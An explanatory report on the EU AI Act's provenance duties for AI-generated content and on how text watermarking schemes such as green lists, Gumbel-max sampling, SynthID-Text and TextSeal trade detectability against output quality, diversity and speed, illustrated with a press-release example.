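# What provenance requirements cost AI models, and who should pay

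## What do provenance requirements ask for, and of whom?

A provenance requirement is a legal or contractual duty to make it possible to tell where a piece of content came from. Such duties are recent for AI output. The European Union included one in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. The part on generated content has applied since 2 August 2026. China and California have their own rules, but most of the current debate stems from the European one. The lawmakers explained in the Act's *Recital 133* that people find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic content from human-made content, which makes fraud, impersonation and manipulation at scale easier.

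Provenance requirements rely mainly on three tools. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, such as in word choices or pixels, that software can detect. A content credential is a cryptographically signed record, attached to a file, that describes how the file was made. Logging means keeping records of what people asked a model, what it produced and what actions it took.

### One press release, three instruments

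Suppose a heat pump company is about to open a factory. A press officer asks a chatbot for a 400-word press release and a picture of the finished building, because the real one still has scaffolding on it. She changes a few sentences, pastes the text into the company's website and uploads the picture. A local news site copies both.

If the chatbot's maker uses a watermark, its software steers the model's word choices so that they match a pattern set by a secret key, a number only the maker holds, more often than they would by chance. Readers don't notice the pattern, but when the maker runs its detector on the news site's copy, the detector finds it and reports that the text probably came from this model. The detector's reliability is measured by its detection rate, which is the share of marked passages it finds, and its false positive rate, which is the share of unmarked passages it wrongly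 flags. Because the pattern is in the words, it survives copying and pasting, but it weakens when somebody rewrites or translates the text, and a headline is too short to show it. An ordinary watermark also doesn't record who asked for the release or which sentences the press officer wrote herself.

The picture can also carry a content credential, a digitally signed record that might name the AI system, the company behind it and the time of creation. Altering the record breaks the signature. Unlike the watermark, the credential gives a definite answer rather than a probability. But it is stored separately from the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't include it. The text on the website has no credential because plain text has nowhere to store one. If the press officer had published the release as a PDF, the file could have carried one.

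A log on the maker's servers would hold the most information. It would contain her prompts, the draft, the time and the account she used, and only the log would show that she asked for a building without scaffolding. Anyone with access could compare the draft with the published version to see what she changed. But the news site's readers don't have access, and the log lasts only until the maker deletes it. It is also a fairly detailed record of one employee's working day.

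None of the three can establish whether the factory will open when the release promises. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which sets out how companies can comply with the EU rule, says in its part on visible labels that they inform people about the artificial origin of a text or picture, and that its trustworthiness is a separate matter.

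### Tokens and entropy

Marking a picture means adjusting a few of its millions of pixels. Text offers far less room for a mark because of how a language model writes. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts the next step.

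Entropy measures how open each of these choices is. If the tokens on offer have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If a draft reads "The factory will open in" and the model gives 25% each to "March", "April", "early" and "spring" as the next token, the entropy is 2 bits. After "the European Investment", if the model gives 99% to "Bank" and 1% to some other token, the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

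A text watermark depends on steps where several words would do equally well. At those steps, the secret key can determine which word appears without making the sentence worse. Where only one word fits, such as "Bank" in an institution's name, the provider has to leave the token alone or risk a wrong word. Passages full of fixed names, quotations and standard phrases therefore have little room for a watermark, even when they are long.

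This report divides watermarks into two kinds. A distortionary watermark raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others. A distortion-free watermark leaves the probability of every next token unchanged when averaged over secret keys.

### The parties

The law assigns duties by role. The provider is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, which in the example is the chatbot's maker. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the provider's duties apply wherever the maker is based, as long as people in the EU use the output. If the chatbot runs on another firm's model, as many do, its maker is still responsible for the mark but may rely on one that the model's developer has built in.

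The deployer is the person or organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or product, here the heat pump company. The press officer is a user rather than a deployer because she acts on her employer's instructions. The deployer's duties also don't apply to someone who makes a fake video at home for private amusement, even if he posts it on social media.

A platform may then carry the release to a wider public. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, found that the Commission's draft guidelines generally did not count companies as deployers when they only host or pass on other people's content. The largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. Readers, whom the requirements are meant to serve, have no duties and depend on everyone upstream to keep the marks intact.

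This scheme works poorly for open-weight models. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run the model, alter it, and remove the step that adds the mark.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". When judging feasibility, providers may consider the limits of each type of content, the cost of implementation and the state of the art.

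On a plain reading, that qualification limits how good the marks must be but doesn't remove the duty to mark. A provider can therefore argue from cost for a weaker mark more easily than for no mark. The article mentions the costs of implementation, which certainly include engineering and computing, but it is unclear whether they also include a chatbot writing slightly worse. Much of the dispute over text watermarks depends on that question.

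The duty does not apply where the system performs an assistive function for standard editing. If the press officer had written the release herself and asked the chatbot to correct her grammar, the result would need no mark. It is less clear whether the exception would cover a request to make the whole release livelier. The European Commission also excludes source code, short strings of characters, output that only other machines process, and intermediate products in closed industrial settings. Excluding code removes one of the hardest materials to mark, since so much of a program's wording follows from its syntax.

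Article 50(4) puts a different duty on deployers, who must disclose visibly or audibly that content was made or altered by AI. The duty covers deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. It also covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The picture of the factory probably qualifies as a deepfake, since it shows a real place in a state it has not yet reached. If so, the company must label it and may not rely on the provider's hidden mark. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a lighter form of disclosure.

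The text might also need a label, because a factory opening could count as an economic development of public interest. But the duty does not apply if a person with relevant knowledge has checked the substance, not just the spelling, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. So readers of the news site would probably see a label on the picture but not on the text, though the chatbot drafted most of it.

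These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the deadline for the marking duty to 2 December 2026 for providers whose systems were already on the market. Providers of newer systems had to comply at once, and deployers got no extension. The same regulation postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including logging duties, to December 2027 and August 2028.

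Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover for the preceding financial year, with some allowance for smaller firms. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The AI Office, part of the Commission, takes over in certain cases, chiefly where one company supplies both the model and the system built on it, as with the best-known chatbots.

### What signatories to the Code promise

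Article 50 doesn't specify how to meet its requirements, but the Code of Practice does. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then assessed it as adequate, so signatories may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

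Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs up to a section must accept every commitment in it. Under the European Union's regulation, such codes create no presumption of conformity, so a signatory that does a poor job can still be in breach. Non-signatories may face more requests for information and may have to compare their own measures with the Code's, point by point, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). In practice, the Code therefore serves as a benchmark for them too.

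For images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF, providers commit to two layers of marking: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The drafters did not name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, concluded that only C2PA fits the description. Most content credentials use this format, which comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

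Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is the only option. Signatories must apply one to any free-form text longer than 200 tokens, even though the drafters conceded that watermarks may be less reliable at that length than in very long text. The 400-word press release is well over the threshold.

Under the European Commission's Code, logging is optional and is not enough on its own. The Code limits any log to output and expressly creates no general commitment to keep prompts. Signatories therefore don't have to keep the only record that would show the request about the scaffolding.

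Providers also commit to offering a free detector. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the detector is expensive to run, but they may never charge regulators, journalists or researchers. For plain text, providers may restrict the detector to verified experts, on the grounds that weak results could mislead the public. In that case, the news site could check the press release but its readers could not.

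Under the quality standards, marks should survive compression, cropping, paraphrase, translation there and back, and printing followed by scanning, as far as technically feasible. Providers must test this before launch and regularly afterwards, using their own benchmarks until the field has common ones. By 2 February 2027 they must also have a way for detectors to work across companies, so that a fact-checker doesn't have to try each one in turn. But a provider can meet all four of the Act's criteria without measuring whether marked text is worse than unmarked text. The Code requires watermarks to be imperceptible, but an imperceptible watermark may still make an answer worse.

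Deployers make simpler promises. They agree to place an "AI" icon or equivalent label where people will see it when they first encounter the content, and to keep an internal process for doing so. To leave its text unlabelled, a company that is not already a regulated media outlet must name the person or entity with editorial responsibility and describe how review works, but it need not document each review.

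### Five kinds of cost

Arguments about provenance rules often treat "the cost" as a single quantity. There are at least five, and they fall on different people.

1. Quality of output. If a watermark pushes the model towards words it would otherwise have avoided, answers may become less accurate or less well written. Users bear this, mostly without knowing it.

2. Output diversity, which is how much a model's answers differ when the same prompt is run several times. A press officer who asks for ten slogans wants ten different ones. Each answer can be as good as before while the set as a whole narrows, so a test that scores answers one at a time will miss the loss.

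3. Speed and computing. Adding a mark takes some work at every step or on every file, and someone has to run the detector. The provider pays first, and may pass the bill on.

4. Lost privacy or product features. A log of prompts can expose what people asked in confidence, and a careless credential can reveal who made a picture. A provider may also withdraw a feature, or never launch it, because it cannot mark what the feature produces.

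5. Compliance work. Providers have to test, document, train staff and answer regulators. Deployers have to decide, release by release, whether a picture is a deepfake and whether anyone has really reviewed the text. For a large AI company this is a small department, while at a firm the size of the heat pump maker it probably lands on the press officer.

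## Why would a text watermark change a model's quality at all?

The first two items on that list, worse answers and less varied ones, arise when the software picks the next token. A provider adds a text watermark by changing the code that makes this pick, without retraining the model. Whether quality or variety drops depends on how that code uses the model's probabilities.

Suppose the press officer's draft has reached "The new factory will create 300", and the model gives "jobs" a probability of 0.6 and "positions" 0.4. Either word would fit. Ordinary software picks between them at random, choosing "jobs" about 60% of the time. A watermark makes that choice depend on the provider's secret key.

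The main schemes all begin by feeding the key and the last few tokens into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. This number is the seed for choosing the next token. Claude's watermark uses the previous four words (Raschka, *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, 2026). A detector with the key can recompute every seed from the text alone, so it doesn't need to run the model.

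### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) uses the seed to split the vocabulary at random into a new green list and red list at every step. In the simplest version, the software never prints a red token. A human writer who has never seen the lists picks red about half the time, so the chance of writing 16 tokens without a red one is 1 in 65,536. That makes detection easy, but the writing gets worse. After "Barack", for example, "Obama" is on the red list half the time, and the software then has to print something else.

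Their softer version became the standard one. A model's raw output is a score for each token, called a logit, and the software converts logits into probabilities. The soft rule adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token before that conversion. If the green tokens together had probability G, a green token with probability p moves to

p × e^δ / (G × e^δ + 1 − G)

If δ is 2, with "positions" green and "jobs" red, then e² is about 7.39 and the probability of "positions" rises from 0.40 to 2.96 / 3.56 = 0.83.

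Readers wouldn't mind "300 positions", but the same boost also applies where only one word is right. Suppose the model gives "Bank" a 99% probability after "the European Investment". If "Bank" is red and the alternative is green, the alternative's probability rises from 1% to about 7%. Averaged over all the ways the two words can be assigned to the red and green lists, the risk of a wrong word rises from 1% to 2.3%. That increase is small at any one step, but a long document has many such steps.

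The size of the distortion therefore depends on how much probability the model already gave to the green tokens. Deng, Seif and Xie (2026), in *Watermarkability*, measured it with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Raising a green set from probability M to a target τ costs at least

τ ln(τ/M) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − M))

The formula gives a value in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Raising the green set's probability to 0.99 gives about 0.86 nats if the model had already assigned it 0.4, and about 4.5 nats if the model had assigned it 0.01. Deng and colleagues compared 12 pairings of a model with a watermark rule. Pairings with higher values generally also showed a larger rise in perplexity, which measures how improbable the finished text is under the original model.

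The detector counts green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold four standard deviations above that, at about 128 green tokens, which gives a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. With δ = 2, their marked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the test caught 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were low-entropy passages, typically ones where the model had reproduced human text from its training data.

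### Gumbel-max sampling

In a November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI, proposed a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The software still samples from the model's distribution, but it uses pseudorandom numbers generated from the key instead of random ones.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang et al., 2026), which describes a watermark from Meta, sets out the rule and its proofs. The seed gives every candidate token a number R between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. If "jobs" has p = 0.6 and R = 0.5, and "positions" has p = 0.4 and R = 0.7, the scores are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.315 and 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.410, so the software picks "positions".

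The less likely word came out here, but the watermark hasn't changed its odds. Across all possible keys, "positions" still comes out exactly 40% of the time. It comes out whenever its R is larger than the R of "jobs" raised to the power 2/3. For R spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of R^(2/3) is 3/5, so the chance of "positions" is 1 − 3/5, or 40%.

In the general case, if R is uniform, −ln R divided by p behaves like a random waiting time with rate p, and the token with the largest R^(1/p) has the shortest wait. When several independent waiting times of this kind run at once, the chance that a given one ends first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates. Here the rates are the token probabilities, which add up to 1, so each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it.

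The mark is detectable because the chosen tokens tend to have a high R. The detector recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). Each token contributes 1 on average in text written without the key, and about 1.49 in marked text when the choice was between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's Gemini uses a different method, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). The software draws a batch of candidate tokens from the model's distribution and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, the seed assigns every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. The software pairs off the candidates and keeps the one with the higher number from each pair, flipping a coin for ties. The winner of the final round goes into the text.

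With a single round and two candidates, both draws are "jobs" 36% of the time, both are "positions" 16% of the time, and there is one of each the remaining 48% of the time. The key affects the outcome only in the mixed case. If "positions" has a 1 and "jobs" a 0, the chance of "positions" is 0.16 + 0.48 = 0.64. If the numbers are reversed, it is 0.16, and if they tie, it stays at 0.40. The table compares the three schemes, assuming that half the vocabulary is green.

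| The key pushes towards | Green list, boost of 2 | Gumbel-max | Tournament, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positions" | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| "jobs" | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| neither | 0.40 | never happens | 0.40 |
| Average chance of "positions" over all keys | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Only the green list's average differs from 0.40, which makes it distortionary. The tournament is distortion-free only with two candidates per match. With three, the chance of "positions" would be 0.78, 0.06 or 0.40, and the average would be 0.41. Dathathri and colleagues offer that version for cases where detection matters more than quality, because it leaves a stronger watermark.

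One round adds only weak evidence of the watermark, so the experiments generally used 30. Drawing the candidates for 30 rounds would mean over a billion per token, so the software can instead calculate how each round changes the probabilities. Each later round adds less evidence because the earlier ones have used up part of the entropy.

### What "distortion-free" does not promise

The guarantee covers one token at a time, and it holds on average over keys. Both conditions matter in practice.

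The seed depends only on the last few tokens, so if those tokens recur in an answer, the seed recurs too, and Gumbel-max tends to pick the same next word. In bad cases the text falls into a loop. Dathathri and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak guarantee for single tokens from a stronger one for whole answers, under which the probability of the complete text, averaged over keys, matches the model's. To get the stronger guarantee, they use repeated-context masking. The software keeps a list of the contexts it has already used in an answer, and when one recurs, it makes an ordinary random draw that leaves the token unwatermarked.

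Sander and colleagues left masking out of most of their TextSeal tests because repeats are rare once the seed covers three or more tokens. *TextSeal2*, the follow-up from Meta (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), reports that repeats are more common in code and in long reasoning traces.

Averaging over keys hides a bigger problem, the loss of variety under a single key. A provider doesn't pick a fresh key for every answer, because its detector would then have to try them all. With one fixed key, plain Gumbel-max has no randomness left, so the answer to this prompt is always the same, even though 40% of all possible keys would produce "positions". A press officer who sends the same request for a slogan ten times gets the same slogan ten times.

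Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, measured how a watermark affects the variety of a model's answers. They used vLLM, a widely used program for running language models that ships with a Gumbel-max watermark. They asked a small Qwen model 600 trivia questions and collected ten answers to each. All ten short answers were identical for 36% of the questions without a watermark and for 99.9% with the default watermark.

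This also matters for the many applications that sample several answers and treat agreement between them as a sign of confidence. In the same experiment, the share of answers that agreed was a fairly good guide to correctness without the watermark, scoring 83% on a scale where 50% is guessing. With the watermark, it scored 50%. The majority answer was nearly as accurate on trivia as before (54.7%, down from 57.1%), but agreement no longer helped identify which answers to trust.

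Longer responses drift apart because the first repeated context triggers an ordinary random draw, but their seeds can match again just before the final answer. If every response ends with a stock phrase such as "The answer is", the tokens just before the answer are identical, so the seed is too. Guo and colleagues call these phrases template funnels. They also showed that adding randomness to the prompt, or leaving the start of the response unmarked, doesn't remove the problem.

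SynthID-Text is less affected because each tournament starts with fresh random candidates, but Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their standard configuration somewhat reduces the variety between answers.

### Buying variety back

Providers can restore variety, but doing so makes the watermark harder to detect. TextSeal2 includes a proof that no distortion-free scheme can gain more evidence per token than the entropy its key removes, meaning how much the key narrows the choice of words. Schemes differ mainly in how much of that lost variety they fail to turn into evidence.

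TextSeal holds two keys and picks one at random for each token, choosing the second with probability α. The text doesn't show which key produced which token, so the detector scores every token under both keys and takes a weighted average. This reduces the signal's strength, measured in standard deviations, to √(α² + (1 − α)²) times what one key would give. That factor is about 0.905 when α = 0.1 and 0.707 with an even split, in which case the detector needs twice as much text to reach the same confidence.

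The same expression without the square root is the chance that two answers use the same key at a given step, which is 82% for α = 0.1 and 50% for an even split. So an even split halves the detector's efficiency but removes only half of the link between answers. In the trivia test by Guo and colleagues, 59% of questions still got ten identical short answers under an even split, compared with 36% without a watermark.

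TextSeal2 wastes less because it merges the numbers from both keys into a single set and blends in fresh random noise. The detector can then score the merged numbers for every token without averaging across keys. TextSeal2's detection rate on 100-token answers was 8 to 22 percentage points higher than TextSeal's at equal diversity and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The French company Mistral used a different approach in December 2026. Its *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a watermark with several sets of keys, up to 64 in its tests. The software secretly draws one set for each request, so two requests with the same prompt usually get different keys. Mistral reported detecting 91–95% of 256-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with nearly as much variety as unmarked text.

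Adding key sets makes the watermark harder to detect, because a detector that tries more keys needs a higher score to avoid flagging unwatermarked text by mistake. To keep false positives at 1% overall, a detector with one key needs a score 2.33 standard deviations above chance. Guo and colleagues put the threshold at 3.09 for ten keys, and the same formula gives about 3.6 for 64. Even 64 sets don't guarantee ten different slogans. If the press officer sends ten separate requests, the odds are about even that at least two of them draw the same set.

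Repeated-context masking can also work across answers. The software doesn't watermark with any context already used for another answer to the same request, which makes the answers fully independent. But answers to one question share many phrases. In a test on school maths problems with answers in a fixed data format, Guo and colleagues found that only 53% of the scored tokens in an answer still carried the mark. At a false positive rate of 1%, their detector caught 51.6% of answers under a single shared key, 33.1% when each of the ten answers had its own key, and 28.6% with masking across answers.

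The paper's own proposal, SOLO, keeps the masking but bases the seed on two recent tokens plus two picked from further back, so answers collide less often. This raised the marked share from 53% to 68%. But SOLO clears its list after each request, so it protects ten slogans only if the software generates them in one request. A repeated request starts with the same key and an empty list.

Speculative decoding, which many providers use to generate text faster, makes the trade-off worse. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or replaces them. The replacements made up about a third of the text in the TextSeal2 experiments, and earlier schemes either leave them unmarked or mark them with a different key. With diversity held fixed and a false positive rate of 0.1%, turning on speculative decoding cut SynthID-Text's detection rate for 200-token answers from 89% to 50%.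 TextSeal2, which marks the replacements by reusing leftover randomness from the draft, dropped only from 91% to 89%.

### Why facts, sums and code carry little signal

No choice of scheme gets around the entropy limit. For plain Gumbel-max with a single key, the expected detection score S of a marked text satisfies

E(S) ≥ T + 0.645 H

where T is the number of tokens, H is the total entropy in nats, and 0.645 is π²/6 − 1. Unmarked text scores T on average, with a standard deviation of √T. Everything the detector has to go on is in the second term.

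If every token choice in a 200-token passage had the same entropy as the choice between "jobs" and "positions" (0.673 nats), the marked text would score at least 87 points above the 200 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 14 points, so the gap would be roughly 6 standard deviations and the detector would almost never miss it.

If each step instead has an entropy of 0.05 nats, a little less than the choice after "the European Investment", the guaranteed excess falls to about 6 points, or half a standard deviation. A detector set to a false positive rate of 0.1% needs about 3 standard deviations, so it would miss nearly every such passage, even though the provider had watermarked every token correctly.

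Longer texts make detection easier, but slowly, because the excess grows with the number of tokens, T, while the noise grows with √T. Under this bound, a typical marked passage reaches the 0.1% threshold after about 50 tokens at 0.673 nats of entropy and after about 9,000 at 0.05 nats. The Code of Practice sets its threshold at 200 tokens regardless of entropy.

Dates, sums and code have low entropy. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) singles out code as especially hard to mark. The detector can partly compensate by giving more weight to the tokens where the model had a real choice. In the TextSeal tests, a small auxiliary model that estimated the entropy at each step cut the typical probability of a chance match by a factor of about 25. Reweighting helps when the model had a real choice in only some sentences, but not when it had none anywhere in the text.

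Better models may leave a watermark even less room to influence the text. Dathathri and colleagues point out that larger models tend to be more certain of the next token and that training on human feedback can also reduce entropy. Sander and colleagues make a similar point about reasoning models. They find this partly reassuring, because a watermark can do little harm to a model whose output varies little, but the low variety also leaves the detector with less evidence.

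A strong enough green-list boost could still put a detectable watermark in a price list or a column of sums by making the model choose less probable tokens where the most probable one is usually the only correct one.

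## How much quality do text watermarks cost on general tasks?

The first studies of how watermarks affect quality mostly tested green lists and found real losses. *WaterBench* (Tu et al., 2023) tuned four green-list schemes to the same detection strength and ran them on two open models across nine tasks. All four had trouble maintaining quality when GPT-4 judged how well the models followed instructions. In *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks* (2024), Ajith and colleagues tested three variants at settings they considered realistic. Scores fell by 10–20% on classification tasks, about 7% on multiple-choice questions and 5–15% on longer text such as translations. In the worst classification cases the loss was total, which can happen when the answer is a single label and the correct one is on the red list.

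Singh and Zou (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers and found that the watermarked ones lost coherence and depth. All of these findings are dated, because they come from 2023 models and mostly from distortionary schemes. The watermarks that Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic have since described are distortion-free. How much quality is still lost with schemes of that kind is an open question.

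### Twenty million Gemini answers

Google ran the largest test before it switched on its SynthID-Text watermark. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random fraction of Gemini's live queries to a model with the watermark and an equal number to the same model without it. They compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates across nearly 20 million answers. With the watermark, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, differences that chance could easily produce.

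This is a strong design because the questions came from real users, the assignment was random, and nobody knew which version they had. But its precision depends on how many people voted, because both rates are shares of the votes and most people press neither button. If one answer in 200 drew a vote, 20 million answers would yield 100,000 votes. If four in five of those votes were positive, the experiment could rule out a change of more than about half a percentage point. That would be reassuring, but it is much less precise than a sample of 20 million answers suggests.

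Thumb ratings are also a crude measure, because the user sees one answer and can't compare it with the one the other model would have given. Dathathri and colleagues therefore ran a smaller study in which raters saw watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Google's open model Gemma 7B side by side, for 3,000 questions that ask for a simple explanation. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

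### Six programming problems

Meta tested TextSeal's effect on particular skills in more detail. Sander and colleagues ran the model Qwen 3.5-27B on 12 benchmarks with and without the watermark, at two temperature settings. A higher temperature evens out the model's probabilities, which gives the watermark more choices to work with. The table shows average scores in percent.

| Benchmarks | Marked, temperature 0.6 | Unmarked, 0.6 | Marked, temperature 1.0 | Unmarked, 1.0 |
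|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (3) | 72.3 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| Code (2) | 71.2 | 73.6 | 71.5 | 73.7 |
| Knowledge (3) | 39.2 | 38.5 | 36.0 | 34.9 |
| Common sense (4) | 92.6 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| All 12 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 69.3 |

Only code looks worse in both runs. Most of the drop comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, where the score fell from 97.0% to 93.3% at the lower temperature and from 98.2% to 94.5% at the higher one, a difference of six problems each time. Sander and colleagues read the programs that failed only with the watermark and found that in every one, the model had written a correct function that used the type `List` but had left out the line that imports it, so the program didn't run.

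A distortion-free watermark shouldn't make a model omit an import line. A plausible cause is that these tests used one key. The seed came from the last three tokens, and answers to programming problems tend to open their code with the same few tokens. With a single key, the model would then start the same way in answer after answer, either with the imports or with the function itself, whereas an unmarked model would sample its opening anew each time.

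The follow-up test fits this explanation. Sander and colleagues repeated five of the benchmarks with five different keys, along with five unmarked runs using different random numbers. On HumanEval, the marked answers averaged 97.6% and the unmarked ones 97.1%, so the earlier drop disappeared. But the marked scores varied far more from key to key (a standard deviation of 2.4 points) than the unmarked ones from run to run (0.9). Repeated-context masking reduced the spread to 0.7. On the other four benchmarks, the averages moved by half a point or less.

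The watermark caused no measurable loss of quality on average over keys, but a provider that deploys one key or a small set may happen to choose one that lowers quality. The provider can guard against this at little expense by running the benchmarks with the actual key before launch and changing the key if the scores are poor.

### What a test can rule out

"No significant difference" means that the data would be unsurprising if the watermark had no effect, but they may be just as unsurprising if it had a modest one. On HumanEval, a fall from 159 solved problems to 153 is 3.7 percentage points, yet it doesn't reach the usual 5% threshold for significance if one treats the two runs as independent samples. To detect a true drop from 97% to 96% four times out of five, a tester would need about 5,300 problems with the watermark and as many without. Even the five-key average for HumanEval is consistent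 with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about three.

An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is too small to matter. The tester first sets the largest difference that would be negligible, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. A small or noisy study will almost always find no significant difference in an ordinary test, but it fails an equivalence test because its data can't rule out larger differences.

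Sander and colleagues' human comparison is the most informative study of the reader's experience so far because it used an equivalence test. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B answered 6,000 questions with and without the watermark: 2,000 in English and 1,000 each in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Three native-level speakers with postgraduate education judged each pair without knowing which answer was watermarked. They could prefer either answer, call both good or call both bad, and the majority decided.

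Of the 6,000 pairs, the marked answer won 643, the unmarked one won 620, and 4,737 (79%) were ties. The marked answers led by 0.4 percentage points overall, with a 90% interval from −0.6 to +1.4. That is within the 5-point equivalence margin Sander and colleagues had set, and four of the five languages also met it. Arabic raters slightly preferred the marked answers, and the interval for Arabic reached 5.2 points, just outside the margin.

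The 5-point margin is generous. It allows a lead of 300 out of 6,000 pairs, so the unmarked answers could have won 62% of the decided comparisons and the two versions would still have been at the edge of "equivalent". But even at the unfavourable end of the measured interval, the unmarked answers lead by only 36 pairs, winning about 51% of the decided comparisons.

Some of the ties also involved disagreement among the raters. They called both answers good in 2,874 of the tied pairs and both bad in 1,157. In the other 706, the three raters gave three different verdicts, so at least one of them preferred one answer. These split cases were most common in Japanese, where all three raters agreed on only 17% of the pairs. English was the only language where the results leaned against the watermark, with 146 wins for unwatermarked answers and 124 for watermarked ones. Chance would produce a gap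 that large about one time in five.

### Perplexity

Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the original model, is a poor measure of quality. It is easy to compute because it needs no raters or answer key, and many papers cite unchanged perplexity as evidence that a watermark preserves quality.

The press release about the heat pump factory is 400 words long, or roughly 530 tokens. Suppose a watermark replaces "Bank" in "the European Investment Bank" with a word the model gave a probability of 1%. The release now contains an error that somebody will have to correct, and its perplexity rises by about 0.9%. Suppose instead that the watermark makes fifty harmless swaps, such as "positions" for "jobs", each time choosing a word with probability 0.4 over one with probability 0.6. Perplexity then rises by about 3.9%, even though the swaps introduce no errors.

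Perplexity can even improve when a watermark damages text, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write solutions to 5,000 maths problems under each scheme, then kept only those that finished, gave a matching answer and didn't repeat themselves. They kept 48.0% of the unmarked solutions, 48.2% of those with SynthID-Text, 47.0% with TextSeal and 39.8% with plain Gumbel-max. The Gumbel-max figure was lower mainly because the model fell into repetition loops more often, and many of those loops would have had excellent perplexity scores.

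For a distortion-free scheme, unchanged perplexity mostly confirms that the software works as proven. Measuring perplexity can expose a bug, but it can't show whether readers would notice a difference.

### Speed

A watermark adds a small calculation to each choice of token, which takes very little time compared with computing the model's probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues timed Gemma 7B at 15.527 milliseconds per token without a watermark and 15.615 with a 30-round tournament, an increase of 0.57%. Gumbel-max added 0.26% and a green list 0.28%. The tournament would add a twentieth of a second to the roughly 8.2 seconds needed to write the press release.

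Watermarking adds roughly the same amount of work whatever the model's size, so its share of the total shrinks as models grow. Sander and colleagues measured an overhead of 0.3% for TextSeal on a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 0.1% on one with 27 billion. SynthID-Text, set to ten rounds, added between 0.4% and 1.1% on the same hardware.

A watermark could noticeably slow text generation that uses speculative decoding, because the speedup depends on how often the large model accepts the small model's draft. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability 0.7 and the draft is three tokens long, one pass of the large model yields 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 = 2.53 tokens on average. If a watermark lowered that probability to 0.5, the yield would fall to 1.88 tokens and the service would slow down by about a quarter.

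Providers can watermark text without making users wait longer, but the watermark may be harder to detect. Dathathri and colleagues describe a method that does this, and another that keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow the system down. They tested the fast method with Gemma 2B drafting three tokens at a time for Gemma 7B, and the large model accepted drafts about as often as without the watermark. Sander and colleagues found the same with TextSeal, where the large model accepted between 29% and 46% of drafts, depending on its size, with or without the watermark.

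In TextSeal's 6,000-question comparison, the model wrote 207 tokens of reasoning per question without the watermark and 240 with it, an increase of 16%. The answers barely changed in length. Counting both, the model produced about 10% more tokens, and at that rate the watermark would cost some thirty times more than its calculations alone.

Sander and colleagues attribute the increase to sampling variance. They may be right, since the test again used a single key. But reasoning grew longer in all five languages, by 28% in Arabic and Hindi, and the main tests ran without masking, which could allow repetition that lengthens the reasoning. Rerunning the test with several keys would be an easy way to settle the question. For now, the usual claim that watermarks need no extra tokens is true of the mechanism and probably of text length, but the only published comparison found an increase.

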